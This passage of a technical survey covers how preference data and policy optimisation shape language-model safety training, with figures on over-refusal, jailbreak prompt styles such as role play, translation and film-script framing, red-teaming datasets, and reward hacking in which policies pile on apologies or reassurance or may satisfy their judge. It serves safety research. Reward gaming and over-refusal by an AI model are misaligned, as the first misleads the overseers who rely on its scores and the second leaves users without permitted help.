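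Prompts change again when the model is deployed. A style that makes up 0.01% of use would appear only about three times among the 31,000 prompts InstructGPT used for PPO. Users who want harmful answers may also learn which style works and use it more. If the style with a gap of −0.5 grew from 1% to 20% of harmful requests, average compliance would rise from 1.3% to 11% at β = 0.5, and from 1.0% to 20% at β = 0.1, even if the model didn't change.

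### A helpfulness reward on harmful prompts

One Anthropic experiment comes close to showing what happens when harmful prompts are missing from the preference data but present in policy optimisation. As a comparison for Constitutional AI, a method in which an AI model judges harmlessness by written principles, the researchers trained one policy on human judgements of helpfulness alone. They report using the same prompts in all their reinforcement learning runs, including more than 490,000 red-teaming prompts that a language model had written for this stage. A reward model trained only on helpfulness therefore apparently scored this policy's answers to many harmful requests.

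The researchers tested their policies on 64 held-out red-teaming prompts, with 256 responses to each, and scored the harm with a language model trained on human ratings. The helpfulness-only policy became more harmful as training continued, while policies also rewarded for harmlessness became less harmful. The researchers caution that the scores may not be well calibrated, but the opposite trends are informative. These trends match the preference for compliance that Tanwar and Atanasova found in small helpful-only reward models.

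Poor prompt coverage best explains this failure. The preference data lacked a whole class of requests, which is a much larger gap than one missing prompt style. A missing style might do less damage because the reward model would have learned something relevant from other harmful requests.

### Many bad answers, few good ones

Bai and colleagues had the opposite problem with early policies that recommended therapy to any unhappy user. Their preference data had plenty of red-teaming prompts, and they used the same prompts in policy optimisation, but the response pairs contained many bad answers and few thoughtful ones.

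During training, the policy's scores on held-out red-teaming prompts climbed to the upper end of the range found in the comparison data, where the reward model had few examples. Its scores on helpfulness prompts stayed well within that range. The researchers concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and probably under-optimised helpfulness.

The policy therefore handled harmful prompts badly mainly because the preference data contained too few high-quality responses to them. More comparisons between bad and slightly less bad answers would not have fixed this. Gaps in prompt coverage probably contributed to the over-refusal, since the policy gave the same reply to users who were merely unhappy. As a partial remedy, Bai and colleagues used a larger share of helpfulness prompts in policy optimisation. They also proposed asking workers to choose the best response, so that a model could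 learn to explain why a request is harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it, a skill they compared to hostage negotiation.

Two other experiments by the same team support the view that reward models are less reliable at high scores. In one, the researchers split the comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimised a policy against the first model and scored its responses with the second. The two models agreed early in the policy's training, but later the second gave lower scores. This method would miss any fault that both halves share.

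The other experiment compared two datasets, each with about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons. One contained only responses from the original models, while the other also included responses chosen as the best of several and responses from policies already trained with RLHF. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained on the second dataset. The conversations also differed, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of response coverage, but it rules out the amount of data as the explanation.

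### Reassurance and apologies

Constitutional AI avoided most of the flat refusals but produced a different kind of reward hacking. When Anthropic's researchers trained policies for too long, the policies responded too harshly to harmful requests or added stock reassurance to most replies. One policy's answer to a question about whether terrorist attacks can be justified was a long condemnation followed by the assurance that "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

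The cause is more likely to be the AI judge's labels than a shortage of harmful prompts, since the preference data for harmlessness covered about 183,000 red-teaming prompts, 42,496 written by people and the rest by a language model. If the judge usually preferred the more reassuring or more disapproving of two harmless replies, the reward model would learn to reward these qualities without limit, and policy optimisation would produce more and more of them. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, which supports this explanation.

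When the AI judge reasoned in writing before choosing, the probabilities it gave were nearly always close to 0 or 1. Restricting them to between 40% and 60% gave better results. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 99% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 4.6 and a 60% preference to a gap of 0.4. At β = 0.5, the first gap would multiply the odds of the preferred response by about 9,800 and the second by 2.25. Less confident labels therefore reduce the damage from a wrong preference, though they also weaken the effect of correct ones.

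The instructions given to human judges can affect what counts as a failure. In this project, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer thoughtful replies to evasive ones when both were equally harmless. Under those instructions, the harmlessness scores of a policy trained on older human judgements fell late in training. The researchers suspect the policy had become more evasive, which the older judgements had probably rewarded.

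Apologies can attract undeserved reward in the same way. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to responses containing an apology. The policy produced more and more apologies until training collapsed. The paper gives no figures for this case, and its dialogue experiments used general chat prompts, so it doesn't show what would have happened on harmful requests.

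Even a modest bonus for apologising would be enough to cause this. Suppose 1% of a policy's responses contain an apology and the reward model gives those responses one extra point. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy would include an apology in 99.6% of responses. A developer who measured refusals of harmful prompts by searching for apologies would see a large improvement, even if many of the responses went on to supply what the user had asked for. The most likely cause is that apologies were more common among preferred answers in the preference data, but the paper doesn't give enough detail to confirm this.

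### Safety pairs for DPO

DPO can make a model less safe even on the prompts it trains on. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports an experiment on two models that already refused most unsafe requests. The researchers sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt. Both were often refusals, so DPO often trained the models to prefer one refusal to another. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B. It fell by similar amounts on test prompts.

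The paper calls the cause "likelihood displacement". DPO widened the probability ratio between the two refusals, but the preferred refusal also became less likely, and some of the lost probability went to harmful answers. In a simpler test, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" sharply raised the probability of "Yes". This closely resembles the three-response example. The problem was response coverage. The models had trained on these prompts, but many of the pairs contained no harmful answer whose probability DPO could lower.

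*More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varied the source of the responses but kept the prompts the same. They fine-tuned six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on general and safety data, then trained them with DPO on 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. They tested each model on 100 requests from AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, and counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4o gave the response the worst score on a five-point scale. The table averages the results across the six models.

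| Preferred response | Rejected response | Average attack success | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response from the original dataset | The model's own | 57% | 31–69% |
| A larger model's | The model's own | 55% | 33–69% |
| GPT-4o's | The model's own | 54% | 30–66% |
| Best of six similar-sized models, by reward model | Worst of the same six | 28% | 3–45% |
| Original dataset's labels | Original dataset's labels | 26% | 4–41% |
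| Best of 11 models, by reward model | Worst of the same 11 | 22% | 4–39% |
| Best of the model's own, by reward model | Worst of the model's own | 14% | 1–29% |

All six models were safest when they learned from their own responses. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with 10,000 prompts from Anthropic's harmless data. The choice of data made little difference on general benchmarks, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the difference in safety. Because the paper gives no attack success rates from before DPO, the results show which pairs led to less safe models, but not whether training on any of them made a model less safe.

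The researchers attribute the difference to mixing responses from several models, but the table suggests a more specific cause. The three worst methods always label responses from one source as preferred over those from another, regardless of content. When a reward model chose among responses from 11 models, average attack success was only 8 points higher than with the model's own responses. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from pairs in which the source of a response reveals its label.

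A model can fit such pairs by learning to recognise GPT-4o's writing, without learning anything about harm. A linear classifier could separate GPT-4o's responses from the model's own almost perfectly, and the DPO loss on these pairs fell close to zero within the first few training steps. With pairs made only from the model's own responses, the classifier did worse and the loss fell gradually. But attack success was lowest when pairs were moderately separable, perhaps because a model can learn little about safety from responses that are nearly indistinguishable.

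Wang and colleagues tried to identify the shortcut by removing likely clues from the pairs that combined the dataset's preferred responses with the model's own. Attack success was 51% before any change, 49% after they matched average lengths, 60% after they removed formatting marks, and 53% after they matched the responses' relevance to the prompt. With only 100 test requests, these differences could be due to chance, but none of the changes lowered attack success much.

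Every method used the same 10,000 prompts, so differences in prompt coverage can't explain the results. The fault was in the responses and how they were paired. The shortcut is one plausible mechanism. Another is the drift that Song and colleagues describe, since DPO can reduce its loss by making the model's own rejected responses less likely without making safe ones much more likely. The paper doesn't report the probabilities of safe and harmful answers throughout training, which would help separate the two explanations.

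## Choosing which unsafe prompts to add, and how many

Better response pairs can't make up for a prompt style that is missing from the data, so a developer has to add prompts in that style. The developer can rewrite or translate existing prompts, take new ones from real conversations, pay people to write them, or train a model to find them. These methods differ in price and in how much new judging they require.

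### Rewriting and translating old prompts

The easiest way to add prompts is to rewrite existing ones. A language model can quickly turn a plain question about fraud into an order, a scene from a film or a message in slang. If the old responses and label still fit, nobody has to judge the pair again. Machine translation is almost as easy, but it can make the two responses harder to tell apart, as may have happened in the low-resource languages that Shen and colleagues studied.

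Neither method adds new requests, so both work best for a dataset that already covers many kinds of harm. Rewriting is also limited to the styles the developer thinks of.

Giving extra weight to the few pairs already in a rare style takes even less effort. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) tested this on five datasets, including skin images, book reviews and census records. Giving more weight to under-represented groups helped most when a group was very small, but a better mixture of data helped more than weighting did. On the book reviews, extra weight made predictions worse. None of these datasets concerned safety, but a handful of role-play pairs probably won't represent role play well, however much weight they get.

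### When an old judgement survives a rewrite

Rewriting a prompt can make an existing preference judgement wrong. The judgement is most likely to stay correct when one response clearly refuses and the other fully complies, because the refusal is still better as long as the rewritten prompt asks for the same harmful thing.

The judgement no longer holds if the rewrite removes the harm. A request for a robbery plan might become a request for a film scene about a bungled robbery, and most judges would then prefer the scene to a refusal. Keeping the old label would train the reward model to favour refusing requests for harmless fiction.

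*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes how researchers guarded against this when they built WildJailbreak, an open dataset of 262,000 prompts with answers. They had GPT-4 write 50,050 plainly worded harmful requests and GPT-3.5 write a refusal to each. Language models then rewrote the requests in adversarial styles that real users had tried as ways to get past refusals. One classifier discarded rewrites that no longer seemed harmful, and another those that contradicted the original request. Each of the 82,728 remaining rewrites was paired with the refusal written for its plain version.

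The researchers also rewrote harmless requests in adversarial styles, but had GPT-3.5 write a new answer to each. The difference makes sense because a short refusal fits almost any version of a harmful request, but a helpful answer has to address the details of the prompt.

Preference pairs are harder to reuse because they also contain a rejected response. If the rejected response is a plain list of steps and the new prompt asks for a poem, the label is still correct, but the pair gives the reward model no example of a harmful poem. The developer should then sample new responses from the current policy and have people or an AI model judge them.

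Pairs in which both answers are refusals, or both are harmful, also need fresh judgements. The original judge may have preferred one answer for its tone or level of detail, and either quality could matter differently in the new style.

A developer can estimate how many labels still hold after rewriting by having people judge a sample of the rewritten pairs again. If they confirm 190 of 200 labels, the disagreement rate is 5%, give or take 3 percentage points. The developer should compare this with the rate for pairs that were not rewritten, since judges often disagree even when the prompt is unchanged.

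### Real conversations and rounds of red-teaming

Real conversations contain styles that a developer might not think of. *WildTeaming at Scale* searched two public collections of chatbot conversations and kept about 16,850 prompts that had drawn harmful answers from a lightly safety-trained model. GPT-4 then listed the tactics each prompt used to disguise or justify its request. Merging duplicates left 5,688 distinct tactics. The real prompts used 6.3 tactics on average, compared with 1.8 in a sample of 500 prompts from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data.

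This sample probably lacks harmful requests in styles that OpenAI's Moderation API handles badly, because it includes only single-turn conversations that the API had flagged. The API missed nearly all the unsafe pairs in Ji and colleagues' test. Rolf and colleagues warn that collecting more data from a particular group, such as speakers of one language, can subject people to surveillance or bypass their consent.

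Red-teaming in rounds lets people respond to the current model, while old conversations show what they tried on earlier ones. Bai and colleagues ran a similar weekly cycle for about five weeks. In each round they trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers talk to it and compare its responses, and added the new comparisons to the old ones. They then trained a new reward model and a new policy on the enlarged dataset. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses less varied, so they offered workers several versions of the policy at once.

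The final reward model ranked 74% of held-out pairs correctly when the responses came from the original model, but only 67% when they came from the weekly policies. The researchers attribute the lower accuracy to good responses being harder to tell apart. In such a cycle, accuracy on new data is therefore likely to fall even if the reward model is improving.

The results support collecting data in rounds, but they don't show that rounds of red-teaming would fill sparse cells, because all 22,000 weekly comparisons were about helpfulness.

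The range of prompt styles depends largely on who writes the prompts. Early in the project, about 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data, and the workers invited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk were all based in the United States. More rounds with the same people might add few new styles. A developer could instead assign cells to writers, such as by asking Swahili speakers to write role play.

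Meta also collected preference data in weekly batches for its Llama 2 models. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that reward-model accuracy was still rising with more data when collection ended. That is a good reason to keep collecting, but average accuracy can rise while accuracy on rare prompt styles stays as low as before.

### Harmless prompts in the same style

If every new prompt in a style is harmful, the reward model can learn to favour refusal whenever a prompt uses that style. Suppose a refusal scores 2 points above an answer on plain harmful requests and 2 points below it on plain harmless ones. The developer adds only harmful film-script prompts, and the reward model fits them by giving refusals s extra points on any film script. At s = 2, the refusal's lead is 4 on harmful scripts and 0 on harmless ones, so refusing a harmless script scores the same as answering it. At s = 4, the reward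 model predicts that judges will prefer the refusal on harmless scripts 88% of the time. The loss on the new pairs keeps falling as s grows, so the developer can detect the error only by including harmless film scripts.

WildJailbreak makes it possible to test this, because it has four parts: 50,050 plain harmful prompts, 50,050 plain harmless ones, 82,728 adversarial harmful ones and 78,706 adversarial harmless ones. The harmless prompts resemble harmful ones in wording or style. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 300,000 ordinary instructions, with refusals removed, plus different parts of WildJailbreak. The full mixture had 50,000 examples of each type.

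The first three result columns give attack success rates. The "outside" prompts come from a separate collection of human-written adversarial prompts. The last two columns show how often the model refused harmless prompts.

| Safety data added | Plain harmful | Adversarial harmful | Outside adversarial | Plain harmless refused | Adversarial harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 8.4% | 0.8% |
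| Plain harmful | 5.0% | 58.2% | 49.3% | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| Plain harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| Adversarial harmful | 32.1% | 1.0% | 44.3% | 7.2% | 54.8% |
| Adversarial harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| All harmful | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 10.0% | 54.4% |
| All four parts | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 8.8% | 1.6% |

Training on adversarial harmful prompts without adversarial harmless ones made the model refuse more than half of the harmless prompts in that style. Training on plain harmful prompts caused much less over-refusal, probably because the ordinary instructions already included many plain harmless requests. A developer therefore needs to balance harmful and harmless prompts within each style, not just across the whole dataset.

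Adding harmless prompts also lowered attack success on plain harmful prompts and on the outside prompts in all three comparisons, even though the added examples contained no refusals. With adversarial data alone, for example, success on the outside prompts fell from 44.3% to 16.0%. One likely explanation is that the model could no longer rely on style to detect harm and had to learn more about the request itself. On WildJailbreak's own adversarial test, however, attack success rose slightly, from 0.2% with all the harmful data to 1.7% with all four parts.

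The quality of the answers mattered too. When the researchers instead added older public safety data, including preferred responses from Anthropic's dataset, attack success on plain harmful prompts was 66.0%, higher than with no safety data. They suspect that many of the preferred responses were better than the rejected ones but still poor, which fits what Chehbouni and colleagues found when they read the responses.

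All these models learned by imitating answers. For a reward model, the equivalent of a harmless example is a pair in which judges prefer a helpful answer to a refusal.

### How many safety examples are enough

Bianchi and colleagues found that harm began to fall when they added 100 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions, and that 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce it substantially. With 2,000, the model was overly cautious on more than half of 50 harmless test prompts, such as questions about killing weeds or shooting a photo. Scores on general benchmarks hardly changed, so they would not have revealed the problem.

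Bianchi and colleagues suspect that their data contained too few harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. The WildJailbreak results suggest that this is only part of the explanation. The WildJailbreak model trained on plain harmful prompts had no such lookalikes in its data, and safety examples made up about 14% of that data, compared with 9% for Bianchi and colleagues' most cautious model. Yet it refused only 10.4% of plain harmless prompts. The comparison is rough because the models, refusals and test prompts all differed, but it is evidence against a fixed limit on the share of safety data. The larger and more varied set of ordinary instructions may have kept the WildJailbreak model from refusing more harmless prompts.

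Covering a wider range of styles takes more examples. When the WildJailbreak researchers mixed their data with 150,000 ordinary instructions, 2,000 safety examples helped considerably. But they needed up to 60,000 for more than 95% of responses to be satisfactory across harmful and harmless prompts, both plain and adversarial.

None of these figures translates directly into a number of preference pairs. It is safer to add pairs in steps, perhaps doubling the number each time, and to measure the reward gap on harmful prompts and on harmless lookalikes after each step. If the gap on harmful prompts stops improving or the gap on harmless lookalikes gets worse, more pairs of the same kind are unlikely to help.

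### Training an attacker and a defender together

An automated adversary can keep searching for new phrasings as the policy improves. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) trained two language models against each other. The attacker rewrites a request, and the defender answers the rewritten version. The researchers alternate between training the defender and training the attacker, holding the other model fixed each time.

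The safety classifier Qwen3Guard supplies the reward. The defender gains points for safe answers, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, plus a term for using the right output format. Training used 15,000 harmful and 15,000 harmless prompts from WildJailbreak.

The attacker began with examples based on the 20 rewriting methods in SORRY-Bench. During training, it started to combine styles in ways those examples did not, such as role play in another language. An attacker like this could help fill the cells that combine styles, which are hard to fill by hand.

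The table compares versions of the method, all starting from Qwen2.5 7B. The harmful and harmless adversarial prompts come from WildJailbreak, and the plain harmless ones from XSTest.

| Training | Attack success, adversarial harmful | Answered, adversarial harmless | Answered, plain harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| Plain harmful prompts, no attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% |
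| Attacker that never learns | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
| Attacker without its starting examples | 8.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| Full method | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |

The full method left the model more vulnerable than any of the simpler versions, but had the advantage that the model still answered nearly all harmless prompts. On WildGuardTest, another test of adversarial prompts, the method lowered attack success from 36.5% to 2.3%. The balance was worse with a 14-billion-parameter model, where the share of plain harmless prompts answered fell from 93.6% to 88.8%.

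The choice of judge affects how large the improvement seems. With Qwen3Guard as judge, attack success on plain HarmBench requests fell from 25.0% before training to 1.9% afterwards. In a separate test with GPT-4o as judge, it fell only from 25.6% to 13.4%. The two tests may have differed in other ways, but we would expect this gap if the defender had partly learned to satisfy the judge that rewarded it. The attacker has little incentive to expose such errors, because it gets a lower reward for a harmful answer that the judge misses than for one that the judge catches.

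Wen and colleagues prove that, at the equilibrium of this game, the defender gives only safe answers to every possible prompt, if a safe fallback such as a refusal always exists. But they define an answer as safe when the defender's reward isn't negative, so the guarantee depends on the judge's accuracy. Real training also only approximates the equilibrium. In a test of multi-turn conversations, at least one of ten attempts succeeded for 85.4% of harmful requests after training, compared with 94.9% before.

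The method needs extra computation, and the researchers found that the attacker's success depends heavily on its starting examples. The method also trains the policy directly, without producing preference pairs. To get pairs, a developer could keep the attacker's prompts, sample several responses to each and have people judge them. Those judgements would also help to find the classifier's errors.

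### Using a reward model to find its own errors

Another approach is to search for responses that the reward model scores wrongly. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, use one language model that tends to write good responses and another, trained on reversed labels, that tends to write bad ones. As the models write, they use the reward model's scores to steer the first towards good responses that score low and the second towards bad responses that score high.

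The search starts from the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which the researchers expect to have the most influence on the reward model. They keep a new response only if the reward model misranks it, scoring a good response below the original rejected one or a bad response above the original preferred one. They then add the corrected pairs to the data and retrain the reward model from scratch.

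The researchers tried this with a 7-billion-parameter model on 42,537 pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data and 75,077 from BeaverTails. On average, the new reward models were less affected when the researchers made responses wordier, repeated harmful phrases or misspelt harmful words, but did slightly worse when harmful words were capitalised. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on Anthropic's data and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails. With only 512 test pairs from each dataset, these small losses could be due to chance.

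This method improves response coverage but leaves the prompts unchanged. Pathmanathan and Huang don't expect it to make a reward model robust to every restyled paraphrase. The pairs with the lowest loss probably also come from styles the reward model already handles well. A developer could repair a thin cell by starting the search from prompts in that cell instead. The developer should check the results, because the method relies on the first language model writing good responses and the second writing bad ones, which may not happen in an unfamiliar style.

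### Dividing 10,000 new pairs among three styles

Once a developer has chosen a method, the remaining question is how many pairs each style should get. Rolf and colleagues model the error on a group as a power of the number of examples from that group, plus terms for the total amount of data and for error that no data can remove. Leaving out the extra terms gives

error = a / nᵖ

where n is the number of examples, a measures how difficult the group is, and p determines how quickly more data helps. To minimise average error, the last pair added to each style should reduce the average by the same amount. This happens when

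n is proportional to (share of use × a)^( 1 / (p + 1) )

Suppose a developer is starting a dataset with 10,000 pairs, and p is 0.5 for all three styles. Error is the share of test pairs the reward model ranks wrongly, counting harmful requests and harmless lookalikes equally, so half the pairs in each style are harmless. The shares of use and the difficulties are invented. The resulting error follows each allocation.

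| Style | Share of use | Error with n pairs | In proportion to use | Lowest average error | Lowest worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English questions | 80% | 2 / √n | 8,000 (2.2%) | 5,412 (2.7%) | 714 (7.5%) |
| English role play | 15% | 4 / √n | 1,500 (10.3%) | 2,815 (7.5%) | 2,857 (7.5%) |
| Swahili questions | 5% | 6 / √n | 500 (26.8%) | 1,773 (14.2%) | 6,429 (7.5%) |
| Average for ordinary users | | | 4.7% | 4.0% | 7.5% |

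Even ordinary users benefit when the rarer styles get more pairs than their share of use. Moving some pairs from English questions to those styles lowers the average error from 4.7% to 4.0%, because the 8,000th English question reduces the error much less than the 501st Swahili one.

For a user who looks for the weakest style, the error that matters is the highest in the column, however common each style is. To protect against that user, the developer equalises the errors, which requires pairs in proportion to a². Swahili questions then get 6,429 pairs instead of 500, and English questions get 714 instead of 8,000. The worst error falls to 7.5%, but the average rises to 7.5% because more English questions are misjudged. Of the last two allocations, the one that equalises the errors is better only if users who seek the weakest style account for more than about a third of the expected harm.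 An allocation between the two may be better than either.

The best mix of new pairs depends on the data the developer already has. If the developer already has 10,000 pairs of English questions, adding 825 English questions, 5,629 role-play pairs and 3,546 Swahili pairs gives the lowest average error. To minimise the worst error, the developer would add no English questions, 3,077 role-play pairs and 6,923 Swahili pairs. Holding back some of the budget is also sensible, because a determined user may find a fourth style that isn't in the table.

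A developer can estimate a and p from a pilot. Rolf and colleagues simulated a pilot with 2,500 reviews of history books and 2,500 of fantasy books, then chose a new mixture to minimise the predicted worst error. The new mixture did better on the worse-predicted genre than an equal split or a split in proportion to the population, without raising the overall error. However, their estimates were unstable, and p ranged from about 0.02 to 0.54 across the five datasets. The value of p greatly affects the budget, since halving the error takes four times as much data when p is 0.5 and about a thousand times as much when p is 0.1.

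Adding training data from a group does not always improve a model's performance on that group. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones et al., 2025) varied a group's share of the training data from 0% to 100% while keeping the total constant. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not its fine-tuning data included any. But a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had not trained on that source. Neither a group's rarity nor the model's initial performance on it reliably predicted which groups would benefit. Extra data tended to help more when the pretrained model represented the groups differently.

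The same could be true of prompt styles. Before paying for 6,429 Swahili pairs, a developer could add a few hundred to the training data for one copy of the reward model and the same number of English pairs to the data for another. If both copies improve equally on Swahili requests, the developer can buy whichever pairs are cheaper.

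## Restraining optimisation where data remain thin

Some cells of a coverage table will stay empty however a developer divides the budget. During policy optimisation, the developer can limit how much the reward model's errors in those cells affect the policy, or use a reward that depends less on collected pairs. Researchers designed most of these methods for unfamiliar responses rather than unfamiliar prompts, and tested few of them on harmful requests.

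### KL penalties and early stopping

The KL penalty and early stopping, which ends training before the policy has moved too far, both preserve the starting model's behaviour, including its unsafe behaviour in styles that the data don't cover.

Raising β also weakens the effect of correct rewards. If a policy starts by complying with 30% of harmful requests, a mistaken reward gap of −0.5 would raise compliance to 98% at β = 0.1 but only to 35% at β = 2. At β = 2, however, a correct gap of +2 would lower compliance only to 14%. A developer could reserve the large β for prompts in thin cells, where the reward model is most likely to be wrong.

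In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B with PPO and found that it became more sycophantic (more willing to agree with users who were wrong) and cheated more often on coding tests. Adding a KL penalty removed about 40% of the rise in sycophancy and 25% of the rise in cheating, but it also removed about a quarter of the gain in helpfulness.

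A policy can also go wrong without moving far from the starting model. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) consider three responses that the starting model gives equally often. The dataset covers a good response well but includes only one comparison involving a poor one. If the poor response's true reward is one point lower than that of the response it is compared with, judges will still prefer it 27% of the time. When they do, DPO learns from that single judgement to make the poor response more likely. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that in some cases of this kind, DPO has roughly a 10% chance or more of falling at least 0.15 short of the best policy, on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1. The result holds for every value of β. It concerns response coverage, but a cell with only one or two pairs carries the same risk.

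A developer who wants to stop training early has to know when quality begins to fall. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the timing depends on how the reward works. Test scores kept improving throughout training on tasks where a program checked the answer, for instance by running code. They improved until about step 2,800 on tasks where a model compared the answer with a known solution, but only until about step 2,100 on tasks with no known solution. Harmful requests most resemble the last group, because no program can confirm that a refusal was right.

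Prompt styles probably differ in the same way, so a single stopping point may come too late for a rare style. Both methods work best if supervised fine-tuning has first made the starting model safe on styles with little preference data.

### Pessimistic rewards and ensembles

A pessimistic reward gives lower scores where the data provide little support. The usual way to estimate that support is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and measure how much they disagree:

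pessimistic reward = mean score − k × standard deviation of the scores

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this rule with k = 1, and also tried the mean, median and minimum of five models' scores. Each reward model can add the same arbitrary amount to its scores for every response to a prompt, so a model that happened to score everything ten points lower than the others would always supply the minimum. To prevent this, they added a small term to the training loss, proportional to the square of the sum of the two scores in each pair, which keeps each pair's scores centred near zero.

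Applying the rule to the four toy reward models reveals a side effect.

| Response | Scores from the four models | Mean | Mean − standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Safe film scene, or answer to a harmless request | 6, 4, 2, 0 | 3 | 0.76 |
| Apology followed by a robbery plan | −2, 0, 2, 4 | 1 | −1.24 |

The four models' mean score already ranks the safe scene above the apology and plan, although one model ranks them the other way round. But all four give the plain refusal similar scores, because the training pairs contained refusals. On a harmless request, pessimism widens the refusal's lead over a helpful answer from 1 point to 3.24. A pessimistic reward favours familiar responses, so it can increase over-refusal when the dataset is full of refusals.

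Pessimism helps less with unfamiliar prompts, because deducting points for disagreement changes the policy only when the reward models disagree more about some responses than others. If they disagree equally about every response to a Swahili role-play request, all the responses lose the same number of points and the policy doesn't change.

Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task at each of three sizes, by fine-tuning five language models five times each. The five language models differed only in their pretraining random seed. Within each size, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs. Yet two models with different pretraining seeds ranked different responses first out of 16 more than half the time. On a summarisation task, the summaries ranked highest by single reward models beat ordinary ones 85.3% of the time on average. This rose to 87.3%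 with an ensemble of five models that shared their pretraining, and to 90% with an ensemble of five that had different pretraining seeds.

The ensembles still failed when all their members made the same mistake. After training for helpfulness, about half the policy's responses contained lists, compared with about 8% of the preferred responses in the data. The ensemble rewarded lists as strongly as its individual members did. Summaries also doubled in length when an ensemble supplied the reward.

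Each model's error has a part shared with the other models and a part of its own. Averaging five models leaves the shared part unchanged but shrinks the individual part, from a standard deviation of 1 to 0.45 if the individual parts are independent. The standard deviation between models reflects only the individual part. If all four toy models had learned the same reliance on refusal wording, they would all score the apology and robbery plan higher by the same margin, and the deduction for disagreement would be zero.

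Reward models trained on the same preference pairs have not seen the same prompt styles, so they may well rely on the same shortcut when scoring them. Eisenstein and colleagues add that disagreement between models tends to understate uncertainty far from the training data, where optimisation can take a policy. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) has since proved that a larger ensemble leads to the policy that best fits the models' average reward, including any bias they share.

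### Rewards from written rules

No ensemble can supply information that is missing from the pairs, but a written rule can. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe how OpenAI added rules to an ordinary reward:

total reward = reward model score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Most of the features φ are a language model's estimates of the probability that a simple statement about the response is true, such as that it apologises, criticises the user or complies. The weights depend on whether the model should refuse the request outright, decline it with empathy (as with self-harm) or answer it. Each case uses 18 to 23 features.

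To set the weights, the researchers had a model write good and bad responses to each prompt, then required the better response in each pair to score at least one point more in total. Suppose the reward model gives a robbery plan 3 points and a refusal 1. The rules must then give the refusal at least 3 more points than the plan.

This took little human labelling. The researchers had trained the reward model only on helpfulness comparisons, which contained no unsafe requests. They labelled 518 responses by hand to tune the instructions for the grading model, and about 300 prompts per category would have been enough to fit the weights. They compared the resulting policy with one whose reward model was also trained on human safety comparisons. Team members judged the responses to 353 prompts without knowing which model had written them.

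| Source of the reward | Responses without unsafe content | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness and safety comparisons | 100% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness comparisons and rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Human comparisons produced a slightly safer policy than rules did, but it refused far more harmless requests. An earlier version had refused every harmless request in the test. Safety comparisons made up just 1% of the reward model's data, and only a third of those for harmless requests included a refusal marked as bad. As a result, the data contained three times as many refusals marked good as marked bad. Mu and colleagues fixed the worst of the problem by adding bad refusals by hand. Rules avoid this gap because they penalise the policy whenever it refuses a harmless request.

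Rules don't remove the need for prompt coverage, since the system has to classify a request before it can apply the right rules. Human labels agreed with only 85% of the automatic labels that marked a prompt as one the model should answer. If the classifier mistakes a harmful request in slang for a harmless one, the rules will reward compliance. Mu and colleagues also used a moderation model to find safety prompts, so their training set may lack the styles that the moderation model misses.

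### Rewarding helpfulness only when the response is safe

Because the rules' contribution is added to the reward model's score, a high enough score can outweigh it. If the rules favour refusal by 3 points and the policy finds a harmful poem that the reward model scores 5 points above refusal, the poem still wins. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a later OpenAI method that multiplies two scores between 0 and 1 instead:

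reward = helpfulness × safety

A response scores higher for helpfulness if it does what the user asked, or if it explains a refusal and offers a safe alternative. A robbery plan might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, and multiplying the two gives a reward of 0. A bare refusal might receive 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and a refusal that suggests how to research a heist novel might receive 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. This difference gives the policy an incentive to improve its refusals, which is missing from data that treat all refusals alike.

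Scoring the response also makes the result depend less on how the user phrased the request. OpenAI trained its earlier model o3 to decide whether to refuse based on the user's apparent intent. o3 answered a neutrally worded question about pyrotechnics but refused a blunter one that asked for the same details.

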